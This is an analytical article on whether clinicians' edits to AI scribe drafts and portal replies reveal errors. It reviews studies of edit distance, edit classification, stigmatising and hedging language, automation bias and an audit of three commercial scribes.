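UC Davis is one of the few places to have published both a measure of editing and a survey of errors from the same group of doctors. Its pilot ran in July and August 2024 with 31 volunteer physicians. For the 960 notes with usable editing data, the median share of words changed was 9.0%, and the middle half of the notes fell between 2.5% and 21.9%. The physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited.

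Physicians varied widely in how much they edited. One changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%. They all used the same scribe, so it seems unlikely that draft quality explains the whole difference. Someone who changes 69% of the words is probably rewriting the note in their own style, or using the draft as a reminder of what to type.

In a separate error survey, Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to assess drafts from their own clinics on two days, and received assessments of 356 drafts. The physicians found that 64 drafts (18%) left something out, 41 (11.5%) contained something the software had made up, and 33 (9.3%) contained real information from the visit that was wrong or attributed to the wrong person. Four drafts showed bias that could lead to unfair treatment. In 19 drafts (5.3%), at least one error was rated 4 or 5 for seriousness. The physicians had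 no concerns about 242 drafts (68%).

Taylor and colleagues published the pilot's editing figures alongside the survey, but did not check whether drafts with serious errors received more edits than error-free ones. They write that they are now investigating how the vendor's figures correlate with physicians' ratings.

A rough check using the published totals gives little support for edit distance as a sign of errors. The physicians edited 85% of the notes but found errors in only 32% of the drafts. If the two samples are comparable, at least half of all drafts were edited even though they contained none of the errors on the survey. The ear, nose and throat specialists had no concerns about any of the 26 drafts they assessed, yet they edited more heavily than any other specialty, with a median of 34.4%. This is the opposite of what one would expect if editing tracked error, but only three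 of these specialists took part and the editing figure comes from 21 notes, so the result could reflect their individual habits.

The physicians in the survey judged drafts from their own visits, in a median of 38 seconds per assessment, so they may well have missed errors. Most of them also assessed fewer drafts than the team had requested. A fairer test would need only the edit distance and an independent error rating for the same few hundred notes.

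### Lighter editing and more invented facts

The hospital-course study at New York University comes closer to such a test. It used 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. Each had two accounts of the hospital stay, one by the patient's own physicians and one by a tool in Epic's record system that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Epic is one of the paper's listed affiliations. Ten resident physicians edited both versions toward a written quality standard without being told which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's chart and three minutes to edit each text. Eight senior physicians, also blinded, then made 200 comparisons of the edited versions.

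The averages given earlier, 31.5% for the AI's text and 44.8% for the physicians', are normalised Levenshtein distances in characters. The semantic change was far smaller, at 2.4% for the AI's text and 4.9% for the physicians'. Residents evidently changed a lot of wording but little content. However, it is unclear what a semantic change of 2.4% means in practice, since it could be harmless rephrasing or could include a reversed instruction.

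Part of the gap between 31.5% and 44.8% comes from dividing the number of edits by the draft's length. The AI's drafts were longer, at 282 words against 226, so the same number of edits produces a lower percentage. Residents made 617 character edits to the average AI text and 782 to the average physician text, and that difference in raw counts could easily be chance (P = 0.63).

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* interprets the lighter editing as a sign that the AI's drafts were better. This is probably right for completeness, since the senior physicians clearly preferred the edited AI texts on that point. But they judged the physicians' version to be freer of confabulations (invented or wrong statements) in 52 of the 200 comparisons, and the AI's version in only 19. They saw no difference in the other 129. Most of the 52 differences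 were slight, and the senior physicians often disagreed about the exact rating.

Still, residents edited the AI's texts less and left more errors in them. A hospital that tracked only edit distance would have concluded that the AI's texts were safer. The researchers suggest several explanations, including automation bias and the three-minute limit they set. They also acknowledge that further validation is needed to determine how much editing is clinically significant. Until then, an alarm that goes off when, say, 30% of a text has been edited has no medical basis.

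### Replies that two clinicians would write differently

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated edits to AI-drafted patient messages by comparing the drafts with replies that clinicians had written without seeing any draft. They had no real edits to count because their hospital network, Dartmouth Health, was not yet using language models with patients. The data came from 146,000 portal conversations with 10,105 patients. They used nearly all of the conversations to train models and set aside about 2,000 to build their tests.

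Their method goes sentence by sentence. For each sentence in the clinician's reply, a judge model looks for matching content in the AI draft. If it finds none, the clinician would have had to add that sentence. Anything left over in the draft counts as something the clinician would have had to delete. The judge agreed with human annotators 96% of the time. Suppose the clinician's reply has four sentences, the draft has ten, and two of them match. The draft then covers 50% of the reply (recall), and 20% of the draft is usable (precision). The score, called edit-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

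edit-F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.29

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that listed the themes of a good reply, scored 0.26. A much smaller model that the team trained scored 0.25. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret these scores as a 25% to 26% reduction in clinicians' edits. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) repeats the 26% figure but attributes it to the team's training method rather than the prompt.

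That percentage is the saving edit-F1 measures relative to a completely useless draft, not a blank page. In the example, a clinician who starts from nothing writes four sentences. With the draft, the clinician adds two and deletes eight, which makes ten edits. A draft with no matching content would need fourteen (four additions and ten deletions), and ten is 29% fewer than fourteen. Gemini's best draft covered 43% of the clinician's reply, and 20% of the draft was usable. For a ten-sentence reply, that means writing about six sentences and deleting about seventeen. "26% fewer edits" is therefore a generous description, though the draft may still save time because deleting is quicker than writing.

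For anyone who reads edit logs, the more important finding is that clinicians agreed little with one another. The team collected three expert replies to each of 40 messages and scored one clinician's reply as if it were a draft for another. The average was 0.24, about the same as for the best models. Heavy editing of a portal reply is therefore normal, and a high edit distance is almost no help in judging whether the draft was wrong.

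The clinicians agreed more about the kinds of things a reply should contain (0.62), and this comparison did expose a recurring fault in the drafts. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special prompting or training did so in 2%. The same models offered a treatment plan in 82% of their drafts, against 19% for clinicians. Patient Care Online describes a 32-year-old woman on medication for acid reflux who wrote that she had persistent nausea. The AI draft suggested changes to her diet, while her physician asked whether she could be pregnant, which would be only a short addition to the draft.

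An advantage of the Dartmouth method over edit logs is that the clinicians wrote their replies without seeing a draft, so no draft could have led them to accept a mistake. But this probably also inflates the estimated edits, because clinicians who are shown a reasonable sentence will often keep it even if they would never have written it.

### Watching for shifts

Edit distance is still useful because it is easy to calculate for every note, and a sudden change in it is worth investigating. Suppose a vendor's update makes the scribe add a paragraph of lifestyle advice to every note, and doctors start deleting it. The average distance would jump within days, and a reviewer who opened ten notes would see why. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes over time, partly because a change in either can mean that doctors are reviewing less carefully.

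Each clinician's edits have to be compared with the same clinician's earlier notes, because a clinic's average can change when the software hasn't. If nine doctors change 9% of the words, a tenth changes 69%, and they all write equally many notes, the average is 15%. When the tenth doctor goes on holiday, it falls to 9%. Edits also need to be measured separately for each section of the note. Yazdany explains in her slides that she doesn't use the scribe's assessment and plan, because writing that section helps her think through a case. In a log, she would appear to reject every plan the scribe drafts, however good it was. She also cites work by Garcia-Agundez and colleagues on whether editing is changing over time, with separate charts for the history of the present illness and for the assessment and plan. That separation seems right, since a rise in one section could hide a fall in the other.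 Note length should be tracked too, because it changes the denominator of the percentage edited. Yazdany reports that the average progress note has grown from 5,683 to 5,961 characters, about 5%.

Averages only pick up errors that are common or take many words to correct. The methotrexate error from the ten invented clinics is rare and takes one word to correct. If the clinics sign 10,000 notes in the month, and ten of them contain a one-word correction in 400 words, the average distance rises by 0.00025 percentage points, which is too little to see on a chart even if every doctor caught the error.

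A hospital that wants to catch such errors has to look at which words changed. The comparison software already lists these changes, so a simple filter could pull out every edit to a drug name, a number next to a drug, or a word such as "stop", "continue" or "no", however small its share of the note. The filter would catch "50 mg" becoming "15 mg" and "continue" becoming "stop", and it would ignore the swapped paragraphs if the software first recognised them as moved text. It would also catch every dose that a doctor changed after a phone call, so somebody would still have to work out why the clinician made each edit.

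## Telling corrections from changes of style or new information

A software search for every edit in which a doctor changed a number next to a drug will find several kinds of change. One doctor may have corrected a dose that the AI scribe misheard, another may have added a dose from the chart that nobody said aloud, and a third may have rewritten the line because they prefer a different order. Counting all three as errors would make the scribe look worse than it is and could hide a real fault. Separating them is difficult because doctors almost never write down their reasons.

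### What clinicians changed at Irvine

The 200 edited notes in the Irvine sample came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. Guo and colleagues divided the changes into 713 "edit units", each the shortest run of whole sentences that contains a change. A unit can therefore hold several individual edits. Eight doctoral students, one of whom was also training as a physician, then assigned each unit all the codes that applied from a set of 11.

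| Subject of the edit | Share of the 713 units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% | "EEG not done" deleted (an EEG records brain activity) |
| Symptoms | 30.3% | "Cramping" becomes "Cramping at night" |
| Medication | 27.3% | "Keppra one pump BID" becomes "Keppra 500 mg BID" |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% | "epilepsy" becomes "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Past medical history | 18.9% | An earlier visit to a kidney specialist added |
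| Social context | 17.8% | "lives with spouse" added |
| Name, age or other identifying details | 8.8% | Misspelled name corrected |
| Lay or technical wording | 7.2% | "pain" becomes "myalgia" |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% | "right arm" becomes "R arm" |
| Certainty | 4.1% | "due to" becomes "likely due to" |
| Courtesy and empathy | 3.1% | "It was a pleasure to see" the patient added |

Most of the clinicians' edits were coded as medical content and few as style, but the codes record what an edit was about, not whether it corrected an error. In the first example, the doctor may have deleted a false statement, if the patient did have an EEG, or a true one that didn't seem worth keeping. The medication code covers wrong doses, but its definition also fits replacing the brand name Lexapro with the generic name escitalopram, so 27.3% is not a rate of medication errors. Guo and colleagues did not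 check whether the drafts or the edits were medically correct.

The list also has no code for moving or shortening text, although Guo and colleagues describe both as frequent. Moving the patient's living situation under another heading may therefore have counted as an edit to social context, which would make the share of medical edits look larger than it is.

Even with these fairly concrete codes, the coders often disagreed. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.568, which counts as moderate. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

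kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two coders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For a code that applies to about one unit in ten, two coders who guessed at that rate would agree on roughly 82% of units, because both would usually leave the code off. A kappa of 0.568 would then mean that the actual coders agreed on about 92%, mostly that the code didn't apply. The coders had trained together on the same examples, and they settled their remaining disagreements by discussion. Judging why a doctor made an edit is presumably harder than naming its subject.

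### The same edit, made for different reasons

In a separate study, *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 users of Abridge's scribe at Irvine, half of them in primary care. In the interviews, held in January and February 2026, they showed the clinicians example edits and asked what had probably driven each one. Twenty-six clinicians talked about making notes more professional and quicker to read, 25 mentioned detail that their specialty needs, 25 mentioned billing or legal requirements, and 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. These figures count people, not edits, so accuracy isn't necessarily the rarest reason for an edit. The team also recruited only heavy users and clinicians with a special interest in medical software.

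Some of the errors they described are the kind a reviewer would hope to find in an edit log. One scribe draft recorded a transplant that the patient's spouse had received as the patient's own. In another visit, a nurse came in to discuss someone else's chemotherapy orders, and the discussion ended up in the note. Another draft made it look as if drugs that a specialist prescribes for overactive bladder were for recurrent urinary infections, for which they would have been inappropriate.

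Other edits had little to do with the quality of the draft. A cancer specialist explained that billing rules require a list of everything covered in a consent discussion, in more detail than anyone would naturally use with a patient. A neurosurgeon has to record how many weeks of physical therapy a patient has tried, because the insurer may otherwise refuse to approve the operation. The scribe could not have included these details if the doctor never said them during the visit.

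Clinicians add words such as "likely" or "possibly" for different reasons. One clinician complained that when they say "possibly this", the scribe writes it as definite, which is a model error. A primary care clinician always writes that nerve damage is "likely due to" diabetes, because there are always other possible causes. Another writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis turns out differently. The change from draft to signed text could look much the same in all three cases.

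### Three labels for each edit

Jeong and colleagues propose a more systematic way to sort edits. They based it on the Irvine team's earlier work and on 30,000 Abridge encounters in more than 50 specialties, using only the assessment and plan from each. Each atomic edit gets up to three labels.

A clinical edit changes medical content, while a non-clinical edit changes only layout, grammar or wording. Clinical edits fall into five subtypes. The clinician may correct a false statement, add something the draft left out, cut something true but unnecessary, make a vague statement specific ("antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin"), or change how certain a statement sounds.

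A clinical edit, which can be a deletion, also gets the label "grounded" or "ungrounded". For example, deleting a cough from the draft is a grounded edit if nobody mentioned one in the recording, because that absence justifies the deletion. Non-clinical edits get no grounding label.

The last label separates "global" edits, which most clinicians would make to the same draft, from "personal" edits, which reflect one clinician's habits. Personal edits are mostly non-clinical, but some are clinical, because doctors also differ in how much they hedge and how much of the patient's history they keep.

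The estimate that over 45% of edited notes contain an ungrounded edit comes from this scheme. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, one of the researchers reviewed a random 20 encounters by hand and judged 80% of the flags correct, and 57% × 80% = 45.6%. Twenty encounters is a very small sample. If 16 out of 20 are correct, the true share of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, which puts the estimate between a third and just over half of the notes. The calculation also leaves out ungrounded edits that the model missed, which would raise the estimate. Even if the share were only a third, ungrounded edits would be an ordinary part of using a scribe.

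Style edits are also common, and software can't easily filter them out with a list of synonyms. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, tried something close to this on 71,173 pairs of note sections from Irvine. They used a dictionary of 71,386 lay terms and their clinical equivalents, and counted how often a lay term disappeared from a section and its equivalent appeared there. They found 7,576 such swaps, in 5.8% of sections, which account for only about 1% of the lay terms that clinicians deleted. (The paper gives 1.2%, but the deletions it lists for the four types of section imply 0.7%.) Lay wording evidently disappears mostly when clinicians cut or rewrite whole passages. The most common swaps, such as "therapy" to "treatment", were rather pointless, and "high blood pressure" changed to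 "hypertension" in only ten sections.

### From a pair of texts to labels

Nobody could label thousands of notes by hand, so Jeong and colleagues built an "edit tagger", a set of instructions to a language model (GPT-5.5). It receives the draft, the final text and everything that the drafting model had to work from, and it goes through roughly these steps:

1. It splits the difference between the two texts into atomic edits.
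2. For each edit, it copies the exact words before and after, and records whether the clinician added, deleted or replaced them.
3. It decides whether the edit is clinical. If so, it searches the input for support and gives its reasoning.
4. If it finds no support, it records whether the edit contradicts the input, is simply missing from it, or could be a doubtful inference from it.
5. It describes the clinician's probable intent in a sentence or two, and labels the edit as global or personal.

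The description of intent is useful for finding patterns. When Jeong and colleagues explored the real Abridge notes, they found that grouping edits by these descriptions worked better than grouping the notes themselves, because it separated the change in meaning from other changes in the text. But a language model guesses the intent, and the Irvine interviews show how easily it could be wrong. If a doctor changes "not lupus" to "low suspicion for lupus" because of concern about a lawsuit, the model may well describe the edit as a medical judgment.

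Jeong and colleagues tested the tagger's accuracy by comparing its labels with experts' labels. They used simulated edits because no real pairs of AI drafts and clinicians' final versions are publicly available. Three small language models drafted the hospital-course section of discharge summaries from records in MIMIC-III, a public collection from intensive care. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written for the same patient, so the added facts came from real clinicians, although no clinician edited the drafts.

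The tagger agreed with a panel of nurse practitioners on whether an edit was clinical in 18 of 24 cases (75%). It agreed with existing clinician annotations on grounding in 117 of 150 cases (78%) for one of the drafting models, with similar figures for the other two. It agreed with the experts on whether an edit was global or personal in only 13 of 25 cases (52%). The tagger had labelled 13 of those edits global and 12 personal, so random guessing would have done about as well. The experts also found this question difficult, and all three who judged each edit agreed in only 64% of cases.

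These figures may not hold for visit notes. Real clinicians' edits are probably messier than those of a language model following instructions. The tagger also used the same model that had made the edits, which might make them easier to interpret. MIMIC-III may also lack some notes that clinicians had at the time, and a missing note makes a well-supported edit look ungrounded. A hospital would have the same problem if it logged the visit transcript but not the chart extract that the scribe had also used.

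Wrong labels do more damage when the tagger's mistakes are consistent than when they are scattered. If it mislabels a random fifth of edits, a fault behind a hundred corrections will still show up in about eighty. But if it labels every change based on a new guideline as a personal preference, and the reviewer discards personal edits, the whole pattern disappears. It therefore seems unwise to discard edits based on the global or personal label. With a large log, reviewers can measure how widely shared a change is by counting how many different clinicians make it to similar drafts.

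Counting clinicians rather than edits also keeps a few heavy editors from skewing the count. Among 207 clinicians with enough notes, Cho and colleagues found a group of 28 whose edits cut the number of lay terms by an average of 133 per section, compared with 16.5 for a typical clinician. The mix of editing styles didn't differ clearly between groups of specialties, so the styles are probably individual habits.

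### Four edits to one note

An invented note shows what the labels can and can't separate. A doctor sees a patient with diabetes, and the scribe drafts this:

*Type 2 diabetes. Continue atorvastatin 14 mg. Blood pressure 134/82, below the treatment threshold of 140/90.*

The doctor changes it to:

*T2DM. Continue atorvastatin 40 mg. Blood pressure 134/82, above the treatment threshold of 130/80. Potassium 5.6 on this morning's blood test, repeat in one week.*

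In the recording, the doctor gives the dose of atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, as "forty". The doctor reads out the blood pressure but never mentions a threshold, so the scribe supplies 140/90 from its own medical knowledge. In this example, a new guideline has recently lowered the threshold to 130/80. The potassium result arrived after the visit in the hospital's record system, which the scribe cannot access.

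| Edit | Clinical? | Grounded? | Global or personal? | What many similar edits would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "14 mg" to "40 mg" | Yes, corrects an error | Yes, the recording has "forty" | Global | A fault in speech recognition |
| Potassium result added | Yes, adds missing information | No | Global, among doctors who saw the result | The scribe doesn't receive laboratory results |
| "Type 2 diabetes" to "T2DM" | No | Not applicable | Personal | A preference that the vendor could offer as a setting |
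| "Below 140/90" to "above 130/80" | Yes, corrects an error | No | Global, among doctors who follow the new guideline | Outdated medical knowledge |

The labels work well for the misheard dose and the abbreviation. They don't distinguish the potassium result from the treatment threshold, because both edits are clinical, ungrounded and probably global. The subtypes help a little, since the potassium edit adds information and the threshold edit corrects it, but a draft could just as easily have omitted the threshold or quoted an old potassium result. The two edits need different repairs. The hospital would have to connect the scribe to its laboratory system to supply potassium results, and the vendor would have to update the model or its reference sources to correct the threshold.

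These two edits differ in whether the new information concerns this patient or medicine in general. A hundred edits adding potassium results would contain many different numbers, because results vary from patient to patient, while a hundred doctors updating a changed threshold would all replace 140/90 with 130/80, because the threshold is the same for everybody it covers. The scheme has no label for this difference, so someone looking for knowledge errors would need to add one.

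### Why monitoring needs edits that training should discard

Discarding ungrounded edits helps keep a retrained model from inventing facts, such as a potassium result that was not in its input. The retraining experiment by Jeong and colleagues on simulated edits supports this precaution.

Monitoring needs ungrounded edits because it is meant to find what the model lacks. A single ungrounded edit usually means little. If sixty doctors independently make the same one, a shared cause is much more likely, and it may well be a missing data feed or an error in the model's knowledge.

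This is an inference from how the labels work. Neither Jeong and colleagues nor the Irvine researchers tested whether groups of similar ungrounded edits reveal such faults.

The Irvine notes offer one small piece of support. Clinicians there repeatedly corrected misspelled names. A model usually can't tell from a recording how a name is spelled, so many of these edits are probably ungrounded. Guo and colleagues point out that most AI scribes don't read the patient's chart directly, so they can't check a name even when the correct spelling is already in the record. Training the model on thousands of corrected names would not teach it to spell the next patient's name, but connecting it to the chart would let it check the spelling. The recurring ungrounded edits show the need for that connection.

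This approach has two serious problems. Ungrounded edits are so common that most must be harmless, and the largest groups may have nothing to do with errors. If every cancer specialist adds the same long list of consent details for billing, that list could easily be the largest group in the log. The vendor could build a template for it, but it wouldn't indicate a medical error. A reviewer would have to recognise such groups and set them aside to see the rarer ones.

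The other difficulty is that "ungrounded" covers information from any source outside the model's input. A hospital could sort these edits further by searching other sources for support in the same way. If the potassium result is in the laboratory records, the scribe is missing a data feed. If the new threshold appears in a current guideline but not in the old one, the model's knowledge is probably outdated. An edit with no support in either place may come from a phone call, memory, or a mistake by the clinician. This search would require a dated collection of guidelines and access to the rest of the chart, and it would produce some errors, but it would leave people with far fewer edits to read.

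### Edits that make a note worse

The signed note is not always the correct version, because clinicians can introduce problems when they edit a draft. An edit log records those changes in the same way as corrections.

The clearest measured example is stigmatising language, meaning words that blame patients or cast doubt on them, such as "addict" for a person with an addiction. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, searched 66,297 pairs of note sections for a list of such terms. At least one appeared in 21.4% of the AI drafts and in 24.0% of the versions that clinicians finalised. Clinicians introduced these terms more often than they removed them, for a net increase of about 1,700 sections. Both totals may well be too high, because the same word can be insulting in one sentence and neutral in another. The comparison between draft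 and final text is more reliable than either total, because the same list applies to both.

The increase matters because other people read the notes. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes stigmatising language as a known influence on clinicians' decisions and reports that it also skews language models' decisions. A vendor that trained its scribe on signed notes without checking them could teach it to write more of these words. A reviewer who treated every edit as a correction would count the absence of such words from the draft as a fault.

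The evidence on hedging is much harder to interpret. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,811 pairs of sections using a list of 536 terms that express certainty or doubt, concentrating on sentences that clinicians had reworded. The rewording made the text less certain in 3,440 sections and more certain in 2,516. The most common single swap, from "likely" to "possibly", occurred 71 times.

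Part of this apparent tendency to add doubt may come from the method. Of the 536 terms, 386 count towards uncertainty and only 46 towards certainty, and the list includes words as ordinary as "or" and "if", so longer text will tend to score as less certain. The clinicians' replacement text was 43% longer than the text it replaced and contained 49% more hedging terms. The rate was about three hedges per hundred words both before and after editing, so the clinicians added hedges mostly in proportion to the words they added.

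Zhou and colleagues did not judge whether the added doubt was justified, and such doubt can make a note more or less accurate. In one of the Irvine notes, the draft gave a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a disease of the muscles and skin. The clinician changed it to a suspected drug reaction, which fits the evidence because the blood tests for dermatomyositis were negative. But if a doctor has firmly ruled out lupus and writes "low suspicion for lupus" for legal protection, the signed note is less accurate than a draft that ruled it out. Both edits replace a definite statement with a cautious one, so counting hedging terms cannot distinguish them.

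Several clinicians can also make the same mistaken edit. Suppose the vendor updates its scribe to use the new blood pressure threshold, and ten doctors who haven't read the guideline change 130/80 back to 140/90. Their edits would be clinical, ungrounded and widely shared, just like the edits that revealed the outdated threshold. Because the doctors agree, a reviewer reading the log would be more likely to blame the draft. The reviewer could confirm that the draft was right only by checking the guideline and the date it took effect.

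## Errors that clinicians sign without correcting

An edit log records mistaken edits, which somebody can then check, but not errors that clinicians overlook. A falling number of corrections may therefore mean only that clinicians have stopped checking.

### Why weaker checking can look like a better model

The number of corrections in a log depends on three things:

r = e × c + f

Here r is the observed rate of apparent corrections, e is the error rate of the drafts, c is the correction rate (the share of errors that clinicians fix before signing), and f is the rate of edits wrongly counted as corrections, such as a dose changed after a phone call. The rates r, e and f are per 100 drafts.

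Suppose every 100 drafts contain five errors and f is zero. If clinicians correct 60% of the errors, the log contains three corrections per 100 drafts. If they come to trust the software and correct only 30%, it contains 1.5. The drafts are no better, and the number of errors in signed notes, e × (1 − c), has risen from 2 to 3.5 per 100, but logged corrections have fallen just as they would if the model made half as many errors.

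| Situation (f = 0) | Errors in drafts (e) | Correction rate (c) | Corrections in the log (r) | Errors left in signed notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Clinicians check less | 5% | 30% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| The model makes half as many errors | 2.5% | 60% | 1.5% | 1% |
| The model improves a little and clinicians check much less | 4% | 30% | 1.2% | 2.8% |

The last row is the most worrying, because the better drafts may be why clinicians check less. It has the fewest logged corrections, yet more errors reach the patient's record than at the start.

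Clinicians also correct some kinds of error more often than others. A clinician will probably notice "left knee" in a note about a right knee, but may not notice a missing allergy. Knowledge errors are especially likely to go uncorrected, because a doctor who learned the same outdated guidance as the model will agree with the draft.

### Faulty replies sent to invented patients

One way to measure c is to give clinicians drafts that contain known errors. Biro and colleagues did this with replies to patients, in a simulation that they published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which were faulty. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the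 four faults:

- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Each of the four faults was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. On average, physicians missed about two-thirds of the faults, so c, the share corrected, was about one-third. An edit log of this exercise would have contained about 27 corrections for 80 faulty drafts.

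At least 65% of the physicians left in the vaccination advice, which is a knowledge error of the kind that edits are supposed to reveal. Omissions are hard to catch. For example, only five physicians flagged the ketoacidosis reply, which gave generic advice about stomach viruses without the urgent warning that the child needed.

Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty replies unedited. Since at least 65% missed each fault, at least a fifth of them must have edited the reply but left the fault in place. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a clinician who edited a draft also checked its medical content.

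This was a small study, and its physicians didn't know the patients. A doctor who has treated a patient for years might read the reply more carefully. But serious errors are probably much rarer in daily use than the study's four in 18, and Biro and colleagues suspected that even in their exercise the many good drafts had made the physicians less vigilant. Afterward, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

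Visit notes still need a similar test. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) write that "the obvious next step" is to study which errors clinicians catch at signing, which suggests that nobody had published such a study by August 2026.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the usual explanation for these misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it in older automated systems: people overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, and they follow the system's advice when it is wrong. Signing a note that omits an allergy is an example of the first form, and signing the incorrect "50 mg" is an example of the second. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the software's design and whether people are held accountable for the result.

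*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that suggests how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Reading an image is different from checking a note about a conversation the doctor took part in an hour ago, so these figures can't be applied directly to scribes.

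A reliable scribe may make the problem worse. In *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, Bala (2026) argues that doctors would stay alert when using a tool that is wrong half the time, but check less carefully when it is right 95% of the time. Bala works in medical billing and offers this as commentary, but Biro and colleagues gave much the same explanation for their results. If the explanation is right, c would tend to fall as e falls, as in the last row of the table.

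### An audit of three scribes

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes to find out what errors clinicians would have to catch. They collected 565 notes, with one product writing two per consultation. None of the consultations involved real patients. Fifty-seven were recordings of British general practitioners with actors, 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40.

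Language models did most of the checking, in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 read every note 12 times, 11 of them for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue.
2. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each compared these candidates with the full transcript, under instructions to reject any that they could defensibly reject.
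3. Where the two disagreed, a third model decided.

The panel upheld 618 findings, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one. Several findings can describe the same mistake, and Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 represent about 265 distinct errors. Some of these might not occur in a hospital, because the scribes had no access to a patient record. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates, the share of affected notes falls to 24.8%.

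Many of the errors would be easy to miss. One scribe halved a dose of paracetamol, and another replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for cramps, with a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead doctors to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

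Some errors recurred in ways that suggest a shared cause. In 22 consultations, one scribe left out the diagnosis that the doctor had told the patient, and it did so with both of its note templates. An edit log would reveal this error only if doctors typed in the missing diagnosis, and they might not bother while they still remembered it.

The figure of one note in three depends heavily on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues compared four ways of judging 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes.

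| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to reject where defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel of two models and a tiebreaker | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before filing | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The standard also changes the mix of errors found. Omissions made up 23.1% of the panel's findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits by human reviewers. The panel upheld only 6.1% of the omissions put to it, but 24.6% of the invented facts, probably because calling something an omission requires judging whether it was important enough to include in the note.

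A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But this support is weaker because the two also judged that all 13 of the candidate errors they saw that the panel had rejected were real. Either the panel was very strict, or clinicians tend to agree when somebody shows them a possible error, which would resemble automation bias.

The researchers work at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, and the study had no outside funding. They didn't test any of their own products, and they published their prompts and findings so that others can repeat the audit. Still, their conclusion that buyers should ask harder questions about evaluation suits their business. They also withheld the names of the scribes, so nobody can check the figures for a particular product.

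The main lesson for the formula is that e and c need the same definition of an error. Under the lenient instruction, the average note had 8.9 errors, many of them matters of documentation practice that a busy doctor might reasonably leave alone. The correction rate would be very low by that standard, but it might be quite high if only dangerous errors counted. An organisation that takes e from a strict audit and c from a lenient one will get a meaningless result.

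### What patients found in their records

The audit didn't measure the errors that clinicians miss, but some patients have found such errors in their own records. Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, collected 44 accounts for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). Several people had noticed mistakes that their clinicians had missed. One, a health professional, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary, had it corrected, and was told it was a typo.

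*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes more of the cases. One test result read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the nerves' coating. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had this damage, which underlies multiple sclerosis. Another scribe replaced a drug with a similarly named one. A third recorded advice the doctor never gave, to continue taking Prozac. One summary left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

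These accounts can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people chose whether to send them in. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians writing their own notes. The accounts do show that some serious errors remain in notes after clinicians sign them, and that patients can supply corrections that an edit log would otherwise lack. But patients can only help if they read their notes, and they may not connect a mistake with AI. In a poll of 4,039 adults that Healthwatch commissioned in April 2026, nearly 90% of those who'd had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used, though in many cases there may not have been one.

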